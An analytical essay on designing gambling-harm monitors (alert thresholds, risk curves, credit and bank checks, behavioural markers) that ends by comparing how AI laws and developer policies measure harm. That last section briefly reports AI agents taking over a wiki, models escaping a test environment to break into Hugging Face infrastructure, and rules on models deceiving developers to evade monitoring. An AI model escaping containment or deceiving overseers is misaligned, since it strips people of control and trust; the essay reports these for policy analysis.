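Designers often don't know the base rate. In the British regulator's 2025 survey, 4.0% of people who had gambled in the past year scored 8 or more on the PGSI. Moore and colleagues pooled English and Scottish health surveys from 2015 to 2018, with 16,648 past-year gamblers, and only 0.7% scored that high. The surveys covered different years and interviewers reached people in different ways, though some of the gap may be a real change. With the Tasmanian sensitivity and specificity, about 12% of alerts would be correct at the higher rate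 and about 2% at the lower one. The monitor would raise nearly the same number of alerts in both cases, so its operators couldn't tell from their workload which rate was correct.

### How sure a monitor should be before it acts

Whether 11.5% is good enough depends on what an alert does. Let *p* be the probability that a gambler is harmed, *B* the benefit of a correct alert and *C* the cost of a false alarm. As with a suspicious payment, the monitor should act when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

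p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a correct alert is nine times the damage from a false alarm, the monitor should act whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. If the benefit and damage are equal, it should act only when the chance is above 50%.

The rule explains why two standard methods put the Norwegian trigger at 4,243 and 23,034 kroner, a factor of 5.4 apart, from the same data. The lower figure maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Suppose the researchers lower the trigger just enough to flag one more gambler, whose chance of harm is *p*. The sample has 723 people who are harmed and 13,907 who are not, so on average sensitivity rises by *p*/723 and specificity falls by (1 − *p*)/13,907. The sum improves as long as *p* is above 4.9%, the share of the whole sample that is harmed, so this method flags everyone whose risk is above average.

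The higher figure maximises the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct alerts divided by the sum of all alerts and all harmed people. Flagging one more gambler, whose risk of harm is *p*, adds an average of 2*p* to the top of that fraction and 1 to the bottom, so the score improves if *p* is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.33, that threshold is about 17%. Norwegian gamblers' risk rose from 5% to 17% only when they spent 5.4 times as much.

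Under the rule, the lower trigger is right if the benefit of a correct alert is about 19 times the burden of a false alarm, and the higher trigger is right if it is about five times. Both ratios come from a formula that statisticians chose for general use, not from anyone's judgement about gamblers. A designer would do better to choose *B* and *C* openly and calculate the trigger from them.

The same algebra applies to the Norwegian income groups. Their F1 scores run from 0.33 to 0.43, so a gambler who spends exactly the group's cut-off for moderate risk has a 16% to 22% chance of scoring 3 or more, depending on the group. The cut-off is about 4,700 kroner a year for people earning under 200,000 kroner and about 27,800 for the top income group.

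Dowling and colleagues also tried favouring one kind of error. When they kept specificity at 50% and made sensitivity as high as they could, the limits fell to between A$115 and A$169 a year. When they did the reverse, the limits rose to between A$1,380 and A$2,306, and up to 21% of the gamblers above them were harmed. They recommend neither set, but they argue that for public advice, missing a harmed gambler matters much more than flagging an unharmed one. That is reasonable for a leaflet, which barely inconveniences an unharmed reader.

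Britain's £150 trigger depends just as heavily on this choice. In bank records and PGSI answers from 424 British gamblers, two-thirds of the people who scored 1 or more passed £150 of net deposits in some 30-day period over a year, but so did nearly half of those who scored 0. The AUC was 0.66. The best balance between the two errors was at £187, with an interval from £70 to £402, so £150 is defensible. The best trigger fell to £39 when preventing harm took priority and rose to £717 when leaving people alone did. That eighteenfold range is almost as wide as the twentyfold range between the £100 and £2,000 figures that people were discussing in 2020. Better data could change these sums, because the sample wasn't representative of British gamblers, but it won't close a gap that comes from a difference in values.

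Nearly half of unharmed gamblers would pass £150, even though Zendle and Newall put their average at £16.41 a month and concluded that checks starting at a £125 monthly loss should rarely affect people without any harm. But a trigger with a moving 30-day window gives each customer hundreds of chances a year to cross it. Someone who deposits £160 before a big race meeting and withdraws £150 a couple of months later sets off a check despite having spent only £10.

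Kasra Ghaharian and colleagues at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, studied bank data from over 243,000 people and found that roughly one in four online gamblers would pass £150. That quarter accounted for about 92% of all the money gambled. Spears (2026), in *A quarter would trigger the UK's gambling financial risk check, study finds*, reports that about half of that group gambled sums that seemed proportionate to their incomes, alongside ordinary spending on things like travel and meals out. These people may still be harmed, but if most are not, checking their means after the trigger could clear a large share of the false alarms.

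A customer's means also affect the alert rule directly, through *B*. Suppose a correct alert saves the customer £100, and a false alarm costs the company £20 in staff time. For Bill, on £2,500 a month, the monitor should act when the chance of harm is above 20/120, or 17%. At η = 1.3, £100 to Ann counts as £329, so her threshold is 20/349, or 6%. Carol's £100 counts as £16.50, so her threshold is 55%. Bill's threshold happens to match the stricter Norwegian method, and Ann's is close to the looser one. If gamblers' risk rose with spending as it did in Norway, the spending level that triggers an alert would be roughly a fifth as high for Ann as for Bill.

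Ann's income also matters through *p*, because the same spending is more likely to harm her. To avoid counting this effect twice, the designer should define *B* as the benefit to someone who really is harmed, since *p* already accounts for Ann's greater chance of harm. If the customer is the one who loses from a false alarm, the welfare weight cancels out and income matters only through *p*.

*C* usually depends most on the response. For a pop-up message, *C* is a few seconds of an unharmed customer's time. At the Tasmanian base rate, if a correct message does more than about 26 times as much good as a wrong one does harm, the rule justifies sending it even to a gambler of average risk. In that case, the company might as well show it to everybody.

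### Does risk jump or climb?

To turn a probability into a sum of money, the designer needs a risk curve, which shows how the chance of harm changes with spending. Researchers disagree about its shape. If the curve is J-shaped, with risk staying low up to some level of spending and then climbing steeply, the bend is a natural place for the trigger, and the exact values of *B* and *C* hardly matter. If risk rises steadily from the first pound, the curve has no bend, and the trigger's position depends entirely on *B* and *C*.

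Early Canadian research by Shawn Currie and colleagues found the J shape, and many guidelines on safe gambling rely on it. Markham, Young and Doran (2015), in *The relationship between player losses and gambling-related harm*, argue that the shape came from how the researchers drew their graphs. The survey had recorded spending in brackets that grew wider towards the top, but the graphs gave every bracket the same width.

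Suppose the risk of harm rises by one percentage point for every £100 spent, and a survey uses the brackets £0–100, £100–500 and £500–2,000. At the midpoints of £50, £300 and £1,250, the risk is 0.5%, 3% and 12.5%. If a graph spaces these points equally, the line through them bends sharply upwards, although the true relationship is a straight line. When Markham and colleagues plotted the Canadian data at the bracket midpoints, the bend disappeared.

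They then used national surveys from four countries, all of which had recorded exact sums. In Australia, Canada and Finland, scores for problem gambling rose quickly with the first losses and more slowly after that, while in Norway they rose at a constant rate. None of the four surveys showed a level below which losing more added no risk. The Australian survey provides little evidence about small losses, because only people who gambled at least weekly or lost at least A$4,000 a year were asked about harm.

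*The shape of gambling risk‐curves for frequency, expenditure and proportion of income* (2021) repeated the test on 2,873 Tasmanian gamblers, plotting the same answers both with equally spaced brackets and with brackets placed at their midpoints. The curves were J-shaped with equal spacing but not with midpoints. This held for both spending and share of income, so dividing by income doesn't reveal a threshold.

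Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023), in *Gambling consumption and harm*, reviewed seven studies of risk curves and called the evidence mixed. Five of the seven found mostly J-shaped curves, but some of those five relied on brackets. The two studies that used exact or rescaled sums, both described above, found a steadier rise. Kesaite and colleagues advise caution about the five, and the evidence for a steady rise is of better quality, although fewer studies found it.

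The same doubt applies to two of the larger studies. Jonsson and colleagues found that risk was fairly flat up to about €54 a month and then rose. But they sorted customers into 20 groups of equal size, and because a few people spend so much, the top groups cover a far wider range of spending than the bottom ones. Muggleton and colleagues report that many links with harm grow stronger once gambling passes about 3.6% of monthly spending, but they plotted people by rank rather than by the share itself. Among gamblers in their data, the typical share for the year was 0.5%, while the top 1% gambled over 58% of their income. Even if harm rose in a straight line with the share, it would curve upwards when plotted by rank.

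The table gives figures from Dowling and colleagues for the proportion of Tasmanian gamblers above each level who were harmed. That proportion rises gradually as the level increases.

| Yearly spending above | Harmed | Share of gross income above | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$154 | 4.4% | 0.42% | 4.3% |
| A$308 | 5.2% | 0.84% | 5.3% |
| A$615 | 7.0% | 1.68% | 6.8% |
| A$1,230 | 11.3% | 3.36% | 9.8% |
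| A$2,460 | 17.2% | 6.72% | 13.9% |
| A$6,150 | 25.5% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| A$12,300 | 33.8% | 33.6% | 31.3% |

Each row averages over everybody above the level, which would smooth out a sudden jump, so the table alone can't settle the argument. It does show that the official-looking limits of A$615 and 1.68% are not special. The share of gamblers harmed is higher above twice the limit than above the limit itself, and only a little lower above half the limit. About one in 20 gamblers was harmed above a level near Canada's guideline of 1% of income, compared with almost one in three above a level near the Dutch trigger of 30%.

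If risk rises steadily with spending, much of the harm falls below any workable trigger, because so many people gamble small amounts. Langeland and colleagues cite an estimate from New Zealand that low-risk gamblers account for 48% of all gambling harm. Among the Norwegian company's customers, between 11% and 18% of those below the €54 cut-off reported harm, depending on the kind of harm, and the rate above it was less than twice as high. A lower trigger would reach more of these people, but it would also flag a great many who are unharmed. Telling the two groups apart requires information other than how much they spend.

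## Judging means from credit records and behaviour

A gambling company can't tell from spending figures whether a customer has lost the rent or spare cash, and it usually knows little else about the customer's finances. It can look for evidence of their means in how they gamble or in outside records, though the most precise records are also the most intrusive.

### Age, postcode and job title

Companies have to verify every customer's age anyway, so using it doesn't intrude further on privacy. But people of the same age can have very different means. In Britain, a 22-year-old software developer and a student of the same age get the same lower trigger, and a pensioner on £1,150 a month has the same trigger as Carol, who has £10,000.

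A customer's address is nearly as easy to use, because companies can look up average incomes by postcode. In 2023, when the regulator still planned to include postcodes in its checks, its leaders defended the idea to a committee of MPs. According to Racing365's *Gambling Commission seeks to reassure MPs over punter postcode checks* (2023), they accepted that a deprived postcode doesn't immediately show that a customer is at greater risk, but thought it gave the company more of a duty to find out. This is a sensible use of an average, because it affects only how closely the company looks. However, it still gives a cleaner in a rich district less protection than a cleaner on the same pay in a poor one.

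The regulator later dropped postcodes and job titles from the required check, but this did not ban them from companies' own risk models. Experian's *Getting ready for regulation* claims that much of the data gambling companies use to find vulnerable players consists of postcode averages or modelled spending. Experian sells credit data as the alternative, but gamblers in the consultation also complained that nobody should be treated as an average.

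### Public insolvency records

Webster and Sutcliffe (2026) write in *Financial vulnerability checks* that the vulnerability check may include bankruptcy orders, debt relief orders, administration orders, individual voluntary arrangements (formal deals with creditors), and county court and High Court judgments for unpaid debts. All of this is public, so checking it intrudes little on privacy.

In the first three months, when the trigger was £500 of net deposits, companies ran the check on an average of 7% of active accounts. They received 78% of the results within ten minutes. A result is valid for six months, and 36% of companies check customers before they reach the trigger, sometimes at registration. A customer who passes at registration and goes bankrupt a month later could therefore gamble for another five months before the next check.

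Webster and Sutcliffe accept that the check can't identify defaults and arrears. Some gamblers in the regulator's consumer research worried that it would miss vulnerable people. Some companies wrongly believed that the check gave them credit-reference data. A company that makes this mistake will take a clear result as evidence that the customer is paying their bills.

The check can also lead companies to overreact. A county court judgment may concern a small or disputed bill, yet some companies' systems respond to one automatically, and the response can include stopping the account. If Carol once ignored a £200 bill that she thought was wrong, such a system could lock her out but do nothing about Dan, who has just gambled away the last £100 of his month's money. Webster and Sutcliffe remind companies that nobody requires them to respond this way, and suggest an automatic deposit limit while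 a member of staff looks into the judgment.

### What the British pilot tested

The credit-reference agencies behind the planned risk assessment collect payment records from lenders and other companies, so their files can show financial trouble before a creditor goes to court. The Gambling Commission began a pilot with the largest online gambling companies in September 2024. The gambling companies sent one or more of three agencies the details of accounts that had passed high-spending thresholds during a past period. Each agency worked out what its assessment would have been on the day the account passed the threshold. No gambling company acted on the results.

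| | Pilot stage 1 | Pilot stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Inactive | Active |
| Accounts | About 300,000 | About 860,000 |
| Assessments | Over 530,000 | About 1.7 million |
| Needed nothing from the customer | 95% | 97% |
| Thin files (included in the row above) | Just over 3% | About 3% |
| No assessment possible | 5% | 3% |

Stage 2 has about two assessments per account because more than one agency assessed many of the accounts. The agencies' individual success rates ranged from 95.5% to 98.6%. A third stage, which used current data, ended in April 2025.

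The pilot easily beat the government's expectation that 80% of assessments would need nothing from the customer. Rhodes calculates that if 3% of accounts reach the triggers and 3% of those assessments fail, about one account in 1,000 will need some other check, compared with six in 1,000 under the White Paper's estimate.

But 97% is the share of assessments in which the agency could find the customer, not the share in which it judged the customer's finances correctly. An agency that found every customer and rated them all as low risk would score 100%, even if some of those ratings were wrong.

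There is better evidence that the flags pick up real trouble. Two of the agencies compared the high-spending customers with their wider British populations. Depending on the gambling company, the customers were two to four times as likely to have a debt management plan and two to five times as likely to have had a default in the previous 12 months. A default means the lender no longer expects the borrower to repay. A government minister told Parliament in June 2026 that the pilot had found financial risk that existing measures miss, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026).

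These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which Rhodes's updates don't give. If 2% of the comparison population had a recent default, 4% to 10% of the high spenders would have one, and at least 90% would not. That would justify checking high spenders, but not treating high spending itself as a sign of hardship.

The regulator also wanted to know how much of a concern false alarms and missed cases were. To count them, researchers would have to compare the agencies' ratings with independent evidence about the same customers, such as their bank statements or survey answers. Rhodes's updates give no rate for either error.

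An outside evaluation might fill the gap. NatCen has been advising on the pilot's methods and the clarity of its data, according to Parallel Parliament. In April 2026 Rhodes said NatCen's reports would be published alongside the decision on what to do next. When she announced that decision in July, she cited none of NatCen's findings, which left the regulator's own updates as the main public account of the pilot. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026), called it "a pilot beset by unresolved issues". That is a fair description of the ratings' accuracy, but it is harsh on the matching, which worked.

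### Disagreements, thin files and failed matches

The best-known of these issues is that agencies can disagree about the same person. Some use data from sectors that others don't, and each has its own rating system. Rhodes reported after the first stage that a green rating means different things at different agencies. After the second stage, the companies were still getting conflicting results and didn't have enough information to understand why.

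Rhodes argues that the differences most likely come from agencies underestimating someone's difficulties, or from adding and removing flags at different times. If so, companies should trust a flag more than a clear result. Suppose each agency has records of 80% of serious debts, and the gaps in their files are unrelated. A company that asks one agency misses 20% of the debts, while one that asks two misses 4%. But a second assessment presumably costs money, and a company that earns a lot from high spenders has a reason to prefer whichever agency raises the fewest flags. The regulator could limit this by publishing how often each agency flags similar customers.

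Rhodes also points out that companies' present methods are even less consistent, and that Britain's financial regulator is working on mandatory reporting to the agencies. These are good reasons to expect the assessments to improve on current practice. She accepts companies' narrower complaint that they need to know how recent and severe someone's difficulties are before they can respond sensibly.

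About 3% of assessments, or roughly 50,000 in stage 2, found a thin file, meaning that the agency could identify the customer but had little information about them, none of it bad. The regulator treats these customers as showing no financial risk, so people don't face extra questions merely because they have never borrowed. However, a lack of arrears is weak evidence about someone who has never had much credit to repay. For example, a student who gambles away a term's rent the day it arrives won't have any arrears at that point.

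In another 3% of assessments, the company sent unusable data or the agency couldn't find the customer. This was more common for customers under 25. Credit records are therefore most likely to fail for the customers who get the lower triggers.

Some failures were the companies' own fault, because they had let customers register with an initial instead of a full first name, or with a commercial address, which may break existing identity rules. The regulator issued a public warning about this in August 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme*). Better registration would fix these cases, but not those of people who have recently moved to Britain or changed their name or address. These people may have to share bank data or documents, while other customers with identical finances do not have to.

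### Bank data

Open banking lets customers share their bank transactions with another company. These can show wages, rent, loan repayments and payments to every gambling company. Dan's bills are paid and his credit file is clean, so of the sources discussed so far, only this one could reveal that he has gambled away his last £100.

Bank records also show gambling that no single company can see. *Across the Bettor-Verse* (Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2022 bank records of about 1.03 million users of a British credit-scoring service, of whom about 650,000 gambled. The median gambler used two gambling companies, lost £95 and deposited 0.53% of their income. The most heavily involved gamblers, about 3% of the total, used five or six companies. A company that watches only its own accounts may therefore see only a small part of what its heaviest gamblers spend. It is less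 certain how much this matters for finding harm. In bank records and survey answers from 424 British gamblers, combining spending across all companies separated at-risk gamblers from the rest only marginally better than looking at companies one by one.

The main weakness is incomplete coverage, because customers have to agree to share their data and can connect a healthy account while leaving out one with an overdraft. People with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, so a designer shouldn't treat a refusal as a sign that the customer is financially secure. A refusal doesn't prove hardship either, since many people value their privacy.

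Bank data also contain errors. *Gambling among indebted individuals*, a Finnish study of bank transactions, had to remove entries of over €1 billion that were clear mistakes. It then relied on medians, which a few remaining extreme values can't distort much. A monitor judging one customer has no such protection, because a single misread salary can decide the result. It also has to recognise payments from gambling companies as returned stakes or winnings, because counting them as wages would make some of the heaviest gamblers look well paid.

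### Documents

Payslips, tax returns and bank statements are the most direct proof of income, but collecting them places the biggest burden on the customer. They also go out of date, so a March payslip doesn't show that the customer lost their job in April. The Dutch regulator also found that a company can choose the most favourable of several payslips.

Rhodes says many British companies ask for documents when they have little need for them, yet fail to help some high spenders in difficulty. She tells companies not to use documents to confirm the findings of a risk assessment, a practice she calls "largely meaningless". That is right as a routine policy, since a payslip doesn't change the fact that a customer has defaulted on a debt. But companies should accept documents that customers choose to offer. If a customer says a flag is out of date, for example, a letter from the lender could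 settle the matter quickly.

### Signs in the way people gamble

A behavioural marker is a pattern of conduct that a company treats as a sign of harm. Markers need no outside data, because a company already records every deposit and bet. Each of the common ones also has innocent explanations:

| Marker | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing losses (betting more to win money back) | Loss of control | The customer had planned to spend the money anyway |
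| Failed deposits | The bank account is empty | The card has expired |
| Cancelled withdrawals | The customer can't leave winnings alone | A change of plan |
| Night play | Gambling is replacing sleep | Shift work |
| Rising stakes | Small bets no longer satisfy | A pay rise |

Failed deposits come closest to measuring a customer's means. If a bank declines a £20 payment, the customer may well have run out of money, whatever their salary.

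Chasing is the hardest to define. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* tried five measures of it on 16,771 European players: chasing within a session, between sessions and between days, making several deposits in one session, and emptying the account. The researchers then examined whether these measures predicted a player's category in Mentor, a commercial tool that rates every active player each day as low, medium or high risk. Mentor uses up to six months of data on money and time spent, along with details such as failed deposits, cancelled withdrawals and high deposit limits. Because the measures and the rating both come from the same account records, a match between them does not show that anyone came to harm.

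The same problem affects much of the field. Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023), in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, reviewed 56 articles and two reports. They conclude that markers reliably distinguish levels of risk and can predict events such as customers closing their accounts or excluding themselves. But they found relatively few studies that compared the records with what gamblers reported about themselves. Many of the papers also come from the same research teams or use data from the same company, mostly in Europe. Catania worked for the gambling company Kindred, though these gaps are stated openly in the review.

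Account records have a big advantage over surveys because people remember their spending badly. Delfabbro and colleagues cite studies in which gamblers understated their losses by more than half. The best design would measure behaviour from account records and harm from customers' own answers. Two studies in the review do something like this. One searched the account data of 14,261 French poker players for signs of a PGSI score of 5 or more, and the other used AI to relate PGSI scores to betting patterns among 1,287 European customers.

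### Models that learn who asked for help

To build a risk model, engineers collect the records of past customers and label each one, for example as "harmed" or "unharmed". The model learns which patterns go with each label and uses them to score new customers. The inputs, or features, usually describe deposits, stakes, losses, time and payment methods, and sometimes age and sex. One study in the review looked for warning signs in customers' emails to the company, comparing 150 people who later excluded themselves with 150 others.

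The label that marks a customer as harmed is usually the weakest part of this research. Gambling companies rarely know who has been harmed, so researchers often use self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the company to bar them, as a proxy. Many people do this because gambling is hurting them, but others in just as much trouble never ask, and some who ask may only be annoyed or cautious.

Suppose 400 of a company's 10,000 customers are harmed. Forty of them exclude themselves, and so do 20 unharmed people. The label now marks 60 customers as harmed and puts the other 360 harmed customers in the "unharmed" group. Engineers then test two models against it:

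| Model | Recall on the label | Precision on the label | AUC on the label | Harmed people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the 400 harmed people | 67% | 10% | 0.82 | 400 |
| Flags exactly the 60 who excluded themselves | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 40 |

The engineers would choose the second model, which misses nine out of ten harmed people. Their test would never reveal the mistake, so a high AUC means little unless the label is a good record of harm.

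The errors may not be random either. If slots players exclude themselves twice as often as equally harmed sports bettors, the model will learn to score slots players higher. A company could use its staff's past decisions as the label instead, but the model would then learn the staff's habits. If they mostly reviewed customers who had lost thousands, the model will learn to treat losses of that size as harm, and the company will have an absolute measure of harm that nobody chose.

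Bank data have similar labels. Finextra's *Researchers use bank data to understand how to reduce gambling related harm* describes research on 1.5 million HSBC customers and 10,000 customers of Monzo, an online bank. Monzo customers can switch on a block on gambling payments. Among those who did, average daily spending on gambling tripled in the week before. Such an increase could be a useful warning sign, but the finding comes only from people who went on to use the block. A monitor trained on their data might miss someone who gambles too much at a steady rate.

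### Can behaviour replace knowledge of means?

The tripling at Monzo suggests that a monitor could partly do without income data by comparing customers' spending with their own past spending. If Ann goes from £5 a day to £15 and Carol from £200 to £600, both have tripled their spending, and the monitor can flag both without knowing what either earns. This is still a proportional measure, but it uses the customer's usual spending instead of income.

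Judging means from credit records and behaviour works for people whose records or behaviour change. Dan gambles £25 every Friday, never chases a loss and never has a payment declined, but by the end of the month he has spent the only £100 he had left after his bills. Behavioural markers will miss him because nothing he does looks unusual, and credit records won't show a problem until he misses a payment. Carol might lose £3,000 in one night after cancelling two withdrawals and doubling her stakes. She can afford the loss, and a check of her debts would show no problem, but she may have lost control of her gambling.

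*Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling* suggests that gambling accounts reveal little about hardship. The researchers translated psychiatrists' nine criteria for gambling disorder into patterns in account data, and applied them to the first three months' activity of 982 new customers of Unibet, a gambling company. A program then sorted similar customers into four groups, which the researchers named non-problem gamblers (646 people), at-risk gamblers (324), emotionally vulnerable gamblers (9) and financially vulnerable gamblers (3). Many adults have little to spare each month, so very likely more than three of these customers had money trouble. Most money trouble probably leaves no clear trace in a new gambling account.

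Markers and means are therefore evidence of two different problems, and a designer shouldn't average them into one score. Suppose a monitor scores Carol at 0.9 for loss of control and 0.1 for hardship, and Dan the other way round. Both average 0.5, so a customer who scores 0.6 on each scale would rank above them, although neither of that customer's problems is severe. A high score on either scale should instead raise an alert that includes the reason, because Carol may need a break from gambling, whereas Dan needs a lower deposit limit and perhaps advice on his budget.

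### Privacy and misuse

GamScore, a British product, takes the use of bank data furthest. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Will GamScore make open banking a household name for hate?* that it reads a customer's account three times a day, and an AI system turns their spending and signs of financial stress into a score for gambling companies. O'Connor, a payments journalist, fears that people who encounter open banking this way will refuse to use it for anything else. He also thinks people should be able to see, understand and challenge their score before anyone else receives it. This modest demand would also help with accuracy, since the customer is the person most likely to notice that the system has misclassified a loan as salary.

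Bettors have raised similar objections for years. The Racing Post's *Concerns raised over use of open banking by gambling operators* reported that the Horseracing Bettors Forum was concerned when companies including bet365 began using open banking to check customers' finances. Customers' consent to these checks is also doubtful if they would lose their accounts by refusing.

Many people accept some financial monitoring, however. In a survey for Money and Mental Health's *Data Protecting* (2019), 51% agreed that the benefits of their bank looking through their data for problems outweigh the risks, and only 11% disagreed, though 52% had worries about privacy. The question was about banks, which already hold the data and may be able to help with debts, so the result is not evidence of support for sending the same data to a company that profits when people lose.

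The British plan limits what that company sees. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), said data protection law allows lenders to share information for these checks if they share it openly and proportionately. Gambling companies may use the information only for the checks, and must tell customers that large losses may lead to checks. The credit industry also had to make an exception to its own rules. Data flow only one way under this exception, so lenders learn nothing from it about anyone's gambling, according to the Gambling Commission's *Regulatory decisions*. An assessment doesn't affect the customer's credit score.

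Commercial misuse is harder to prevent. A company can infer from a clear rating that a high spender probably has no serious debts, which is useful to its marketing staff. The regulator will forbid commercial use and can punish companies for it. But it also suggests that companies send less marketing to flagged customers, so the rating has to reach the marketing system in some form. The regulator could reduce the risk by letting that system receive only instructions to stop marketing, never clear ratings. Even then, the company could work out who had a clear rating, because it knows which customers reached the trigger.

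Some also fear that checks will spread. Bedford, a scholar at the University of Birmingham, offered to bet that Britain would extend its measures. The regulator backed away from using postcodes but has since approved the risk assessments.

Judging means from bank transactions can lead to discrimination that nobody intended. Donations, shop purchases and benefit payments can reveal characteristics that the law protects, such as religion or disability, even if those characteristics are deleted from a model's inputs. A company can test for this discrimination only if it knows which customers belong to each group, so it may have to collect more sensitive data. An outside auditor could hold that data instead, and report whether equally harmed people from different groups are equally likely to get an alert.

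## How AI laws and developers' policies measure the size of harm

California law defines an AI catastrophe by the number of casualties and the value of the property lost, so a developer can report one to the state without knowing anything about the victims' finances. A gambling company, by comparison, needs some of that information to tell whether a customer's losses are causing hardship. European law and developers' own rules for how their models treat people put more weight on the victim's circumstances, but none of these texts includes a method for weighing those circumstances against the size of the loss.

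### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most powerful AI models to plan for "catastrophic risk" and to report critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also have done one of three things:

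- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- escaped the control of its developer or user
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts nearly the same definition. The law that Illinois passed in July 2026 has a "virtually identical" one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

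The casualty thresholds used to be higher. New York's original act covered harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and an earlier draft of SB 53 also started at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators in both states roughly halved the number of people and left the dollar figure unchanged. The dollar threshold divided by the casualty threshold therefore rose from about $10 million to about $20 million per death or serious injury. Probably nobody chose that ratio, and the laws don't let anyone use it to add casualties and property damage together. An incident with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither threshold, although most people would think it worse than one that destroys $1.1 billion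 of property and hurts nobody.

Physical harm to one person can be enough for a report. If a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, that is a critical safety incident in both states. Neither state has an equivalent rule for one person who loses their life savings.

California's AI law is inconsistent about when the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as an incident. Under the reporting rules, it counts if it leads to death or bodily injury. Under the whistleblower protections, it also counts if it leads to property damage or loss, with no minimum sum.

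### "Serious" harm in European law

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that score credit or sort job applications, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for any of them.

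Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose. The cost of the damage isn't decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Companies should also consider whether the damage is permanent or spreads, whether the property has cultural value, and how the loss affects people's livelihood or quality of life.

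Suppose Ann and Carol live in the EU, and a faulty AI system damages both their cars. Ann's car, which cost €2,000 and which she needs to get to work, is a write-off. Carol's cost €100,000 and needs €4,000 of repairs, but she can still drive it. Ann's loss meets every relevant test. Carol's damage is twice as large in euros, but it falls below the minimum because it is only 4% of her car's purchase price.

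The 5% minimum is a proportional measure of a kind, but it divides the loss by the price of the damaged item instead of by the owner's means. It ranks Ann and Carol correctly only because poorer people tend to own cheaper things. If Carol's €40 toaster stopped working for good, the loss would easily meet the 5% minimum. The minimum is also hard to apply to money stolen from a bank account, because money has no purchase price.

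The reference to livelihood is better, since losing a car matters more to someone who can't replace it. But the European Commission puts it in a list with no weights or order of priority, and adds in a footnote that companies should generally consider the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. A company comparing one ruined taxi driver with a large firm's €1 million repair bill could therefore justify treating either as the greater harm.

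Because authorities, like the fraud analysts in the Pix simulation, have limited attention, the draft calls for reports of rights violations only when they are significant and large-scale. A credit-scoring system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, but one that wrongly denies a loan to a single person probably would not, even if that person then loses their home.

Reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Providers of high-risk systems have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the timetable for general-purpose models adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies 15 days for serious harm to property. A larger loss doesn't shorten the deadline. The European Commission's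 *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duty, but ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that a revision has since delayed some of the Act's requirements.

According to DLA Piper (2025), companies have complained that the European definition is too vague to build a reporting system around. The definition can also exclude alarming events that do little damage. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a wiki but caused no measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that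 this incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be.

California and New York address part of this problem by requiring developers to report one kind of incident even if it causes no injury or loss. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A harm monitor could use a similar rule, since an AI agent that hides a £5 payment from its user may deserve an alert more than one that openly makes a £50 mistake.

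### When European law considers poverty

The AI Act comes closest to considering people's means in its list of banned practices. It forbids AI systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific socio-economic situation", as Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give people in extreme poverty as an example. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

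Financial harm can be significant under the guidelines. For the related ban on manipulation, Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the factors to consider: how severe the harm is, whether it builds up, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. This is the fullest list in any of the laws discussed here, though again the factors have no weights.

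Suppose a lender's AI system works out that Ann runs short of money in the last week of each month, and offers her expensive loans then. The ban might well apply. It doesn't apply if an AI agent accidentally pays the wrong €400 bill from her account, however badly she needed the money. Her poverty matters under this law because it makes her easier to exploit, whereas a utility-weighted measure would count it because the same loss harms her more than it would a richer person.

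### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies also publish policies on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That dollar figure is at least a hundred times the threshold in the state laws. If victims lost $1,000 each, it would take at least 200 million of them to reach it, more than the number of households in the United States.

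OpenAI considers reversibility when deciding which risks to track. It tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. But under the framework, reversibility doesn't make one loss count for more than another.

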